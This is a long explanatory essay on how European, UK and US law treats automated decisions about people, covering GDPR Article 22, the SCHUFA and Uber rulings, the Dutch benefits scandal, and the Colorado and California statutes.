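# Automated Decisions About People: How Law and Scholarship Judge Their Legitimacy

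## Automated decisions about people: the basic legal ideas

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system produces wholly or largely by itself. Governments use such systems to pay or stop benefits, assess tax and issue fines, and companies use them to screen job applicants, price insurance and grant credit. Often the software produces only a score or a recommendation, and an official or manager then makes the decision. Lawyers call this decision support. Legislators began to regulate both practices in the 1970s. They asked whether the body had the power to decide in this way and who is responsible for a mistake, and courts still ask these questions.

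From the early 2010s, the Dutch tax authority, which also ran childcare benefits, used an algorithmic system to help estimate which recipients might be committing fraud. Under the harsh legal rules of the time, a suspicion of fraud or an honest error was enough for the authority to reclaim all the benefits a family had received, which amounted to refusing them after the family had spent the money. Thousands of families ran up debts they could not pay, some of which they did not owe, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

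iTutorGroup, an e-learning company, supplies a much simpler private example. A woman applied to it as a tutor, gave her real date of birth and received an immediate rejection. About a day later she sent in the same application with a more recent date of birth, and the company offered her an interview. The trade publication HR Dive took this account from the complaint of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the law against discrimination at work. The agency alleged that iTutorGroup had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and a release from the EEOC (2025) puts the number of qualified applicants who lost out at more than 200. The company denied the allegations and paid $365,000 to settle.

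### Rules, scores and generated text

If the allegations were right, iTutorGroup's software applied the same fixed rule to everyone, one that somebody had chosen in advance and written into the program. Much of the older automation in public offices works the same way, using decision trees to determine a person's entitlement from income, household size and residence.

To produce a statistical score, by contrast, developers fit a model to records of past cases and use it to estimate something about a new person, such as the chance that he will repay a loan. The criterion comes from the data rather than from a written rule. Some of the best-known American litigation over hiring concerns software of this general type. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software vendor Workday in 2023. According to the court's July 2024 order in *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), he alleges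 that employers using its platform rejected all of his more than 100 applications, one of them less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the features now in dispute, including one that compares a résumé with a job posting and one that measures how well an application matches an opening. No court has found that these features discriminated. A hearing on whether the applicants may sue as a group is due on 9 March 2027.

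Generative AI, the newest technique, produces text in reply to an instruction. An agency could have a language model read a claimant's file, summarise the evidence, propose an outcome and draft the letter. There may be no written criterion or score, and the model can give a different answer when run again on the same file.

For most legal purposes these differences do not matter, because the rules attach to the decision and its effect on the person. The US Age Discrimination in Employment Act prohibits employers from discriminating by age, whether they use a clerk or a neural network. The law firm Seyfarth pointed out that the press reported iTutorGroup as a case about artificial intelligence, although the complaint alleged only that an online form asked for dates of birth and that the software rejected people above a cut-off age. The EEOC did not need to show that the software was more sophisticated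 than that. Legislators also have a practical reason not to tie a rule to one kind of software, since they would have to rewrite it when the next kind arrived.

The technique does matter for proof. One applicant using two birth dates could expose a fixed rule, but someone who suspects a statistical score usually needs data on many applicants. Workday argues that the plaintiffs' expert in Mobley's case did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages. The technique can also affect who is responsible for the outcome. *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a commentary in the *Employee Relations Law Journal*, notes that the judge distinguished Workday's alleged role from that of a simple spreadsheet or email tool. It adds that a rejection within the hour might reflect only an employer's own "knockout" criteria.

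### Legality, legitimacy, accountability

A decision is legal if it has a basis in law and keeps within the law's limits. It is legitimate if those who make it have a justified claim to decide in this way. Philosophers usually use "legitimacy" in this normative sense. Social scientists often mean perceived legitimacy, which is whether people accept that claim, and which they can measure. The two can easily differ, since people put up with bad procedures and resent good ones.

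When the Dutch authority reclaimed a family's whole allowance over an honest mistake, it was applying a rule, so a particular demand could be legal. Few would call it legitimate, and the parliamentary inquiry's report of December 2020 had a title that translates as "unprecedented injustice". Some of what the authority did was illegal, because its risk system breached privacy legislation and relied on discriminatory indicators. But the objection to the repayment rule does not depend on that. The demand would have been just as disproportionate if a flawless system or a conscientious official had picked out the same family.

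Suppose instead that a statute required an official to decide every claim, but the authority let a well-tested program grant the simple ones overnight, published the criteria, and gave anyone with a doubtful claim a prompt hearing. The overnight grants would lack a legal basis, yet claimants would have good reason to accept the arrangement. Theories of legitimacy disagree about whether that makes it legitimate. If officials may exercise power only because an elected legislature gave it to them, an agency acting outside its statute has no claim to legitimacy, however well it treats people. On that view, legality is necessary for legitimacy but not sufficient.

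Accountability is narrower, and exists where an identifiable person or body must explain the decision, face judgement for it and bear the consequences. In court filings reported by Bot Mutiny, Workday argues that it only sells the software and that recruiters at each employer choose whom to reject. Even if that is correct, an applicant who is rejected at 1:50 in the morning, as Mobley says he was, cannot tell which recruiter made the decision, or whether any recruiter did.

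### Public power and private freedom

A public body generally needs a legal power for what it does to people. A private firm has freedom of contract, so it may deal with whom it likes, even for poor reasons, unless a law forbids the reason or the method. A person who loses a benefit can therefore ask what legal power the agency had, while a person who loses a job opportunity has to find a prohibition that the employer broke.

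Public bodies also owe duties of equal treatment that firms mostly do not. In 2021 the French tax administration began using image recognition on aerial photographs to find undeclared swimming pools. In 2023 the French Court of Audit objected that the administration used the software only on the mainland, not in Corsica or the overseas territories, so some taxpayers faced scrutiny that others escaped. A company that first tried a new screening tool in one region would probably not have to answer such a complaint.

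French legislators had built the contrast into their 1978 data protection act. Under the final text, printed as the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), a state body needed either a statute or a formal regulation to process personal data automatically. Before issuing a regulation, it had to obtain a reasoned opinion from a new independent commission. If the opinion was unfavourable, the state could go ahead only by a decree that the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, had endorsed. A private company only had to file a declaration that it complied with the act, and could start once it had the receipt.

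Several other bodies of law also apply to automated decisions. Administrative law governs how agencies use their powers, and constitutional law adds guarantees such as due process, the procedural protection owed to a person before or after an adverse decision. In the United States, due process binds governments but not most private firms. Discrimination law applies to employers, lenders and landlords as well as the state, but it covers only certain grounds, such as race, sex, age and disability. Consumer law protects people as customers, for instance when a lender refuses them credit.

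Data protection law crosses the line between public and private more directly than any other body of law, because its duties fall on whoever controls the processing of personal data. Celeste and De Gregorio, in *Digital Humanism*, call the role of the EU's main data protection statute "para-constitutional", because it carries constitutional principles into the use of algorithms without formally being a constitution. In practice, data protection law matters more in the private sector. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, expected the European rule on automated decisions to change private practice more than public, at least in countries where administrative law already gave people broad rights of appeal against government bodies, since they had no such rights against a bank or an employer.

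### The European rule and where it came from

That rule began in France. A news report revealed that the government planned to link its files on citizens under a single identifier, in a project called SAFARI, and the scandal led to the act of 1978. In *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, Djeffal (2020) examined the 1977 parliamentary report for the reasons behind the act's clause on decisions. The legislators had noticed "crime coefficients" in the United States. They feared that decisions would lose their humane character, though they conceded that human decisions are fallible, and they feared a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer". Hardly any of the systems they had in mind existed in France yet.

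The government's draft of August 1976 barred only courts and public administration from assessing human behaviour on the sole basis of automated processing. Parliament extended the bar to private decisions, but limited it to processing that produces a profile of the person or of his personality. It also made the rule stricter for courts. Under Article 2 of the act, an administrative or private decision could not be based solely on automated profiling, and a court decision could not be based on it at all. Article 3 gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing when the results were used against them.

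Very few countries followed. The first international treaty on data protection, the Council of Europe's Convention 108 of 1981, did not mention automated decisions. In 1990 the European Commission put the French formula, almost word for word, into its proposal for a data protection directive, but as an individual right instead of a flat ban. Bygrave quotes the Commission's two reasons. The first was that if institutions decided solely on the basis of a person's "data shadow", that person would lose the capacity to influence decisions that mattered to him. The second was that a computer's result has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker may rely on it too heavily and abdicate his responsibility. This second problem arises when a person takes part in the decision, so a rule that covers only sole reliance on a machine does not protect against it.

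The proposal gained exceptions as it went through the European Parliament and the Council. In its final form, Article 15 of the 1995 Directive covered decisions that had legal or other significant effects and rested solely on automated processing intended to evaluate aspects of the person, such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. A company could still take such a decision when entering into or performing a contract, provided it granted the person's request or safeguarded their interests, for example by letting them put their point of view. A statute could also authorise such decisions if it included safeguards. Bygrave observed that because Article 15 was framed as a right, a member state could comply just by letting people object, and a decision could stand if nobody objected.

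Its successor is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It gives a person the right to be spared a decision that rests "solely on automated processing", a term that takes in profiling, if the decision has legal effects for him or affects him in a similarly significant way. The right falls away in three situations:

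- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the organisation;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable measures to protect the person;
- the person has given explicit consent.

An organisation relying on the contract or consent exception must provide safeguards that at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 sets no such minimum for the statutory exception, but the authorising law must provide suitable safeguards. Public agencies will usually rely on the statutory exception, so a benefit claimant may have a weaker guarantee of reaching a human than a customer of an online lender. Article 22 also bars the use of sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, in these decisions unless the person has explicitly consented or a law in the substantial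 public interest allows it. Safeguards are required in either case.

In 2014 the European Parliament wanted the text to cover profiling decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, which would have included a good deal of decision support. The other institutions did not accept this, so the final text kept "solely", but it dropped the phrase about evaluating aspects of the person. Read literally, Article 22 therefore covers decisions made by a crude fixed rule as well as those based on a profile, though Djeffal reports that some commentators would still limit it to decisions that evaluate personality, or to complex ones.

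Other lawmakers have copied versions of these rules. Article 11 of the EU's directive on police and criminal justice data (2016) is closer to the French original. It requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions with adverse legal or significant effects unless a law authorises them and provides at least a right to human intervention. Outside the EU, Djeffal found French-style bans in Argentina, Morocco and Senegal, near-copies of the 1995 text in Albania, Armenia and Monaco, and rules aligned with the GDPR in Mauritius and Liechtenstein, but no rule in Mexico or Tunisia. France kept its stricter rule for courts after the GDPR arrived. Forteza's *Amendement n° CL104* (2018), which a committee of the National Assembly adopted, again barred judges from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour on automated profiling, even if the profiling was not the sole basis.

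Article 22 is still in force in the EU, where the Court of Justice has read it broadly and the Commission has proposed rewording it. The United Kingdom kept the text when it left the EU but has since replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, according to EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making*.

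## When the law treats a decision as automated

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only if there is a decision about a person, it seriously affects that person, and no human took a meaningful part in it. An organisation that can show that any one of these conditions is not met owes none of the article's special safeguards, but must still follow ordinary data protection law. The regulation does not define "decision", "similarly significant" or "solely", so courts and regulators have had to work out case by case when the article applies.

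### Whether a score can be a decision

SCHUFA, a private German company, tells banks and other businesses how likely a consumer is to pay. It bases this on how people with comparable characteristics have behaved. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) concerns a woman called OQ in the court papers. A lender refused her a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and for the removal of entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the actual decisions. The Hessian data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

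The Wiesbaden judges saw a gap in OQ's right to information about the logic behind an automated decision. SCHUFA could say that it had not made the decision, and the lender, which had, did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The judges asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

On 7 December 2023 the CJEU ruled that SCHUFA's credit scoring was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The Court read "decision" widely enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. It cited recital 71, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, which gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and e-recruiting without human intervention. It treated the calculation as solely automated because all sides agreed that it was profiling.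 To establish that the score significantly affected the applicant, it relied on the Wiesbaden judges' finding that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless it fell under one of the exceptions in Article 22.

If the Court had treated the bank's refusal as the decision, it would have had to ask whether a loan officer considered OQ's application or just passed on the score. Because it treated the score as the decision, the loan officer's conduct matters only as evidence of the score's effect, since it shows how often the bank follows the score. The Court's justification was the risk of circumvention. If only the bank's act could be a decision, a score produced by a separate firm would escape Article 22 even where it settled the outcome. When one company produces the score and another acts on it, the result is close to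 the rule on "predominantly" automated decisions that the European Parliament had failed to obtain in 2014.

A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), an online forum for constitutional law, found it less clear that a score is a decision at all, and noted that the Court's answer depends on the factual finding that the bank nearly always refused a loan when the score was low. If so, the same score is a decision when it goes to a bank that nearly always follows it, and may be mere information when it goes to a landlord who weighs it against references. SCHUFA cannot know which it has produced without knowing how its customers use its scores. Because the finding concerned only low scores, a score can count as a decision even if a high one does not guarantee a loan. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, welcomed the ruling but considered the case clear-cut, because the evidence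 showed that the bank used no discretion of its own. She expected courts to find the idea of a "determining role" harder to apply in other fields.

Authorities have since used Article 22 against other credit checks. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) mentions an Austrian decision of September 2025 against automated credit indicators and a Berlin judgment of August 2026 upholding an order against a solar firm that ran automated credit checks before visiting the site.

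### How serious the effect has to be

A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's legal rights or status, or their rights under a contract, as when a country refuses a person entry. "Similarly significant" effects are harder to identify. In Palmiotto's summary, the factors in the European regulators' joint guidelines are whether the decision could significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, whether the impact lasts, and, at the extreme, whether it leads to exclusion or discrimination.

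Coming under suspicion may affect a person enough to meet the definition of an automated decision in Article 22 of the GDPR. Dutch government bodies used a system called SyRI to combine their data and produce risk reports on people worth investigating for fraud. Biber (2024) recounts in *Between Humans and Machines* that in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague found that such a report had no legal effect but did significantly affect the private life of the person it concerned. The court did not need to decide whether SyRI met the Article 22 definition, because it held that the SyRI legislation breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

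Palmiotto, following the legal scholars Reuben Binns and Michael Veale, infers that Article 22 also covers favourable decisions because, unlike the EU's directive on police data, it does not describe the effects as "adverse". This matters in practice because authorities often automate only approvals. Under the rules of ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation system for visitors who need no visa, the software issues the authorisation if its checks produce no hit, and an official handles every other application.

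Dutch courts have disagreed about how to treat small effects that add up. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, most of them based in Britain, sued in Amsterdam for information about the software that managed their work. In 2021, the District Court held that they had not shown that the automated matching of passengers and drivers had a legal or similarly significant effect (EU Law Analysis, 2021). It said the same of Ola's earnings profiles and its detection of irregularities. But it held that Ola's automated penalties and deductions, which cost a driver money on a particular ride, did have such an effect.

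On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal went further. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber, Ola found to violate drivers' rights*, the decisions that met the test included assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and calculating a "fraud probability score". WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the court ordered Ola to grant the drivers' requests for access. The appeal court's result is more convincing because, although a single ride makes little difference to drivers, the software allocates all their rides, which together determine their income. In a 2026 collective claim, Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, the claimant relies on this point, arguing that Uber's software sets the pay for each ride and chooses the driver without human intervention, and so directly controls which rides and income drivers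 can get.

### How much human involvement is enough

European regulators read "solely" as "without meaningful human involvement". According to the guidelines, the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the result, and must consider all the relevant data rather than simply accept the output. Palmiotto calls this the most contested point in the case law. Regulators have examined reporting lines, chains of approval, staff training and internal policies to see how much discretion the person actually had.

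One of the Amsterdam cases shows how much the classification of a decision can depend on evidence. Uber had permanently closed the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber told the court that its software applied dozens of rules to detect fraud, that two members of a risk team then investigated under protocols requiring them to consider other facts as well, and that both had to agree before an account was closed. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that the judges at first instance accepted, based on this explanation, that the human intervention was meaningful.

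The Court of Appeal disagreed for three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. Fountain Court, a set of barristers' chambers, quotes the finding that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed him in person before closing his account, which the court thought made real human intervention sufficiently plausible. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records a further ruling against Uber that October, with a penalty of €584,000.

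Uber therefore made three automated decisions and one that was not automated, all under the same written procedure. The District Court had judged the procedure as Uber described it, while the Court of Appeal expected Uber to show what its employees had done in each case. That seems right, since a driver cannot know what happened inside the risk team. The interview is a less reliable sign of human review than the outcome suggests. A tax inspector can study a file thoroughly without telephoning the taxpayer, and an interviewer can ask questions with his mind already made up. Still, a conversation leaves evidence and can give the reviewer information that the software never had.

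The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found that no human reviewed Uber's automated decisions to deactivate drivers. The case began when a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, took complaints from 171 French drivers to the French data protection authority, the CNIL. The Dutch authority investigated because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, and it fined the company €824,990,000 in a decision dated 17 August 2026. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the findings, which cover incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers who were flagged for suspected fraud or whose customer ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated drivers whose ratings stayed low. The authority also found that Uber had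 told drivers too little about this, and it noted that the violations had since stopped.

According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), Uber's deactivations of drivers' accounts counted as automated decisions because of a "complete absence of human intervention". The effect was easy to establish, since a driver with a blocked account cannot earn money from rides. PPC Land puts the fine at about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, compared with a legal maximum of 4%.

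Uber has appealed, and no court had given a final decision when the European Data Protection Board published its summary in October 2026. The company's defence, as Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, largely disputes the facts. Uber says that its policies include human review, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it has never automated a permanent deactivation. If it proves the last point, the finding about persistently low ratings would not stand. The temporary suspensions would remain, and the appeal would then depend more on whether a short loss of income is significant enough. The guidelines give weight to lasting effects, which helps Uber. The regulator answers that drivers lost their income without warning, and even a few days may be serious for someone who lives from week to week. Uber also points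 out that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number is relevant to the size of the fine but not to whether the threshold was met, because Article 22 protects each person individually.

### A recruiter with a ranked list

Most automated decisions about people are less clear-cut than Uber's. Suppose 300 people apply for a job. Software ranks them by how well their applications match the advertisement. A recruiter interviews the top ten and never opens the other 290 applications.

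The applicant in eleventh place has a strong case under the GDPR. Her exclusion is the kind of effect the guidelines describe, and recital 71 names recruitment without human intervention. The recruiter decided how many people to see without knowing anything about the eleventh applicant, which weakens any reply from the employer that the recruiter was free to read on. The ranking also determines the outcome more strictly than SCHUFA's score did, since banks refused almost all applicants with a low score and this recruiter rejects everyone ranked below tenth. The software selected the top ten too, but the recruiter then meets them and chooses among them, so for them the ranking is decision support.

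The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 wrote the idea from the European guidelines into UK statute. Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Leiu, in *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, discusses systems that sort cases automatically and leave people to review the exceptions. On her reading, whether the rules apply to these systems will depend on whether the human could genuinely alter the outcome, not on the sorting. She adds that earlier guidance from the UK regulator required the human involvement to come after the automated decision, so the recruiter's choice of ten in advance would not count. The government can change the meaning of "meaningful human involvement" by regulation.

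In the United States, the California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations cover technology that "replaces" or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The recruiter may have the knowledge and the authority, but she reviewed only the rank of each of the 290.

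New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 covers only hiring and promotion. It applies to tools whose score, classification or recommendation is used to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. It also covers screening, so there is no need to argue about whether refusing an interview counts as a decision. Under the city's rules, a tool meets the "substantially assist or replace" test only if its output is the sole factor, carries more weight than any other criterion, or overrules conclusions from other sources, including human ones. The tool must also derive from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence, so the law would probably not cover a fixed date-of-birth cut-off like the one the EEOC alleged iTutorGroup used.

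Colorado uses the widest wording. It covers technology that serves to "materially influence" a consequential decision, and a ranking that determines who gets an interview clearly does. Colorado's result differs from the other four only if the recruiter is more thorough, as in the last column of the table, where she reads all 300 files and treats the rank as one consideration among several.

| Rule | Wording | She opens only the top ten files | She reads all 300 files |
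|---|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | "based solely on automated processing" | Very probably covered | Not covered, unless the rank still settles the result |
| UK, Article 22A | "no meaningful human involvement" | Very probably covered | Not covered |
| California regulations | "replace" or "substantially replace" | Covered | Not covered |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | "substantially assist or replace" | Covered | Covered only if the rank outweighs each other criterion or overrules her |
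| Colorado | "materially influence" | Covered | Probably covered |

All five rules apply to the careless recruiter, but under most of them the employer can avoid this by having someone read the files. That is a sensible incentive if the person really reads them. However, an applicant cannot tell from a rejection letter whether the recruiter read her file, and reviewers of automated output often just approve it. According to PPC Land, the Dutch regulator tried to guard against this in a March 2025 consultation draft, in which it argued that assessors need genuine authority to overrule an algorithm and must use it when the case calls for it.

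### Palmiotto's objection to the line

Palmiotto traces the problem to the division between automated and assisted decisions. She relies on research by Derya Ozkul, who spent a year mapping the technology that European migration and asylum authorities use. In most of the systems Ozkul found, an official still took some part. The fully automated decisions were favourable, such as the Norwegian immigration directorate's approvals of some residence and citizenship applications. In this field, then, Article 22 mainly protects people whose applications were approved.

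Her leading example is the UK Home Office's "visa streaming" tool, in use from 2015. It sorted applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officials scrutinised higher-risk applicants more closely. Applicants of certain nationalities waited longer, and officials were more likely to refuse them. When two campaigning organisations challenged the tool, the Home Office replied that it only allocated applications and did not decide them. The Home Office dropped the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear the case.

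Palmiotto proposes asking what exactly the software does and for what purpose, and she distinguishes three uses. In *automated triage*, software sorts files for the office's own convenience. The UK used it to cope with more than seven million applications from European residents after Brexit, sending the more complex ones to more senior caseworkers. The European Commission considers such systems low-risk, since an official who receives the wrong file can pass it on. In *automated suspicion*, software marks people out for investigation. Since 2019 the Home Office has run a tool that sorts couples who want to marry into green and red categories to find sham marriages. A red result can lead to interviews, visits to the couple's home and a delay of up to 70 days. In the third use, software generates evidence for administrative and court proceedings.

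The Home Office also calls the marriage tool "triage", and Palmiotto objects that the word draws attention away from what happens to the couple. An official decides whether to search their home, so Article 22 does not apply, yet he is there because of the software. She thinks the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, only partly solves the problem. A system in one of the Act's listed areas can avoid the high-risk category if it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision, and its provider judges whether it does. She worries that this treats people's rights as unaffected whenever the software is not dominant. Systems that profile people always count as high-risk, however, so software that ranks job applicants would stay in that category no matter how carefully the recruiter read the files.

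Palmiotto has shown that a decision involving a human can harm people as much as one without, but that doesn't mean Article 22 should cover both. The article is a prohibition, and companies that break it risk a fine of up to 4% of their turnover, so they need to know beforehand what is forbidden. Nearly every office uses software that influences its decisions to some degree. A ban on all such influence would be unworkable, and legislators would probably weaken it into a duty to tell people about the software. That would hurt people in the position of Uber's drivers, who, as the regulator described it, were cut off from their income without anyone having looked at their case. Other laws can also cover decisions that fall outside Article 22. The court in The Hague struck down the SyRI legislation without settling whether a risk report was an automated decision, and the challenge to visa streaming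 rested on discrimination and a lack of transparency. Palmiotto herself wants her categories to complement Article 22, and does not want to abolish it.

The case for a bright-line rule is weaker after SCHUFA and the Amsterdam appeal, because a company must now know how often its customers follow a score, or what two employees did on a particular day, before it can say whether its decision was automated. Some rights also do not need such a narrow trigger. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Metikoš (2023) criticises the Amsterdam Court of Appeal for limiting the right to information about an algorithm's logic to solely automated decisions, when the text of the GDPR also allows a wider reading. The Austrian data protection authority adopted the wider reading in 2020, when it granted a request about a decision that was not fully automated. Metikoš prefers this reading because people have an interest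 in an explanation whenever an algorithm was crucial to the result, even if a human signed it. His argument is also an answer to the main worry about vague thresholds. If a company misjudges whether an algorithm was crucial and only has to give someone an explanation as a result, the consequences are far less serious for it than those of breaching a prohibition.

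## Ban, permission or duty to inform: how statutes regulate automated decisions

Suppose a bank refuses a woman's online loan application without any employee seeing it. In the EU, this is illegal unless a GDPR exception applies. In the UK, it is legal if she can get a human to look at the case afterwards. In Colorado, from 1 January 2027, the bank will have to tell her that software played a part and let her ask for a review. California has passed a ban, but it would not help her because it covers only the discipline and dismissal of workers. Each statute reflects a different idea of what entitles the bank to leave her application to a machine.

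### A ban with exceptions: Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR reads like an individual right, and Bygrave noted that under its 1995 predecessor a decision could stand if nobody objected. In SCHUFA, however, the CJEU treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle. A bank must therefore establish that an exception applies before it makes an automated decision covered by the article. Otherwise it breaks the law, even if the applicant never complains.

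The exceptions for contract, statute and consent show what the legislators thought could justify such a decision. Accuracy is not an exception, so a bank whose software predicts repayment better than any loan officer still needs one of the three. Consent is hard to rely on because the GDPR requires people to give it freely, and an applicant who has no other way to apply has hardly done so. Governments can use the statutory exception more easily, since a parliament can authorise a great deal as long as it adds suitable safeguards.

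For private firms, whether Article 22 permits an automated decision depends mostly on the word "necessary" in the contract exception. The European regulators' guidelines tell firms to consider less intrusive methods, and if an effective one exists, the automated decision is not necessary. The guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to reach a shortlist because people could not practically sift them all. They do not settle how much a firm must spend before human review becomes impractical. A bank that receives 50,000 loan applications a month could hire more loan officers and pass the cost on to borrowers, but it is unclear whether Article 22 obliges it to.

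### Permission with safeguards: the United Kingdom

The UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 reversed this rule. Since 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR have allowed solely automated decisions by default. Article 22B keeps the ban for significant decisions based even partly on sensitive data, such as health, religion or ethnic origin. An organisation may fully automate those decisions only if the person explicitly consents, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

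For all other data, the organisation only needs one of the ordinary legal grounds for processing personal data. One of these is its own "legitimate interests", including commercial ones, provided the person's interests do not outweigh them. The same act created a list of "recognised" legitimate interests, such as preventing crime, that an organisation can rely on without weighing them against the person's interests. However, a solely automated decision may not rest on this list. Otherwise an organisation could have made a decision without either weighing the person's interests or involving a human.

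In return, Article 22C requires the organisation making the decision to give the person information about it and to let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The last three duties resemble the GDPR's safeguards, but they also bind public bodies that automate decisions under a statute. A benefit claimant in the UK therefore has, on paper, a firmer guarantee of reaching a human than one in an EU country whose legislature chose weaker safeguards.

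On this view, an automated decision is legitimate if the person it affects can have it corrected. There is a good case for that. A ban on automated decisions does nothing for someone whom a human official has wrongly refused, and if a bank must assign an employee to every application, its employees may end up approving whatever the software suggests. It may be better to let the software decide and have staff spend their time on disputed cases.

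The safeguards in the British model only help people who use them. Someone who was refused a small loan may try another bank instead, and someone who assumes the computer was right will not ask for a human review. Article 22 of the EU regulation protects these people too, because the bank has to justify its procedure before it decides anything. The British model therefore depends heavily on the information duty. If the notice is vague or just a line in a privacy policy, few people will know they have anything to contest.

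### Colorado: from a duty of care to disclosure and review

Colorado's first statute on automated decisions, SB 24-205, signed in May 2024, covered AI systems that were a substantial factor in decisions in areas such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care, whether or not a human made the final choice. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". The law presumed that a deployer had taken reasonable care if it ran a risk management programme, assessed the system's impact every year and gave the required notices. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the act.

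The 2024 act judged an automated decision mainly by how the system treated groups of people, and it made the organisation responsible for checking this. This helped with the problem of proof, since a bank can look for patterns across thousands of cases that a single rejected applicant cannot see. Businesses objected that the duty was costly and vague. Governor Jared Polis had expressed public reservations when he signed the bill, and in 2025 the legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026.

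By then the federal government was pressing the states not to regulate AI. A proposed moratorium on state AI regulation had failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. States with such laws risked losing some federal broadband money. The order singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, on the ground that it might force AI models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

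An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the pressure had to come through the courts or the states' budgets. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop Colorado from enforcing the 2024 act. xAI argued that the act would make it adjust its model's output to the state's views on fairness, in violation of the constitutional right to free speech. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, arguing that the act violated equal protection because it exempted efforts to increase diversity from its definition of discrimination.

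The complaint about false results has some merit. A lender whose model predicts repayment correctly can still refuse more people from one ethnic group, because incomes differ between groups, and removing the difference would mean departing from the model's predictions. But Colorado's definition covered only "unlawful" differential treatment or impact. A lender would have had to avoid what discrimination law already forbade, and that law generally lets a business defend a practice that serves a legitimate need. The new burden was having to look for discrimination and document the search.

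The legislature replaced the act before any court had ruled on these arguments. SB 26-189, which Polis signed on 14 May 2026, drops the duty of care. An organisation that uses technology to materially influence a consequential decision must tell people so. After an adverse outcome, it must explain the technology's role and give the person a chance to correct wrong data and have a human review the decision. The woman refused a loan would get these protections even if a loan officer had made the final decision with the help of a score. Colorado's law covers a wider range of decisions than the GDPR's rule but imposes lighter duties, which makes its vague threshold easier to accept.

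A disclosure rule treats the person as a customer who can protect her own interests once she has the facts. It is also easier to defend in an American court. Since the Supreme Court's *Zauderer* decision of 1985, judges have been fairly lenient towards rules that require businesses to state plain facts about their own services, while a duty concerning what a model may output invites the kind of free speech challenge that xAI brought. But a bank could refuse qualified Black applicants at twice the rate of qualified white ones and still comply with the new act by sending each of them an accurate notice. Discrimination law would still forbid this, but someone outside the bank would have to discover it.

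### A ban in one field: California

California's SB 947, signed in September 2026, forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss a worker. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill on the same subject, SB 7, in October 2025. He objected that its notice requirements would have applied to businesses using even the most innocuous tools.

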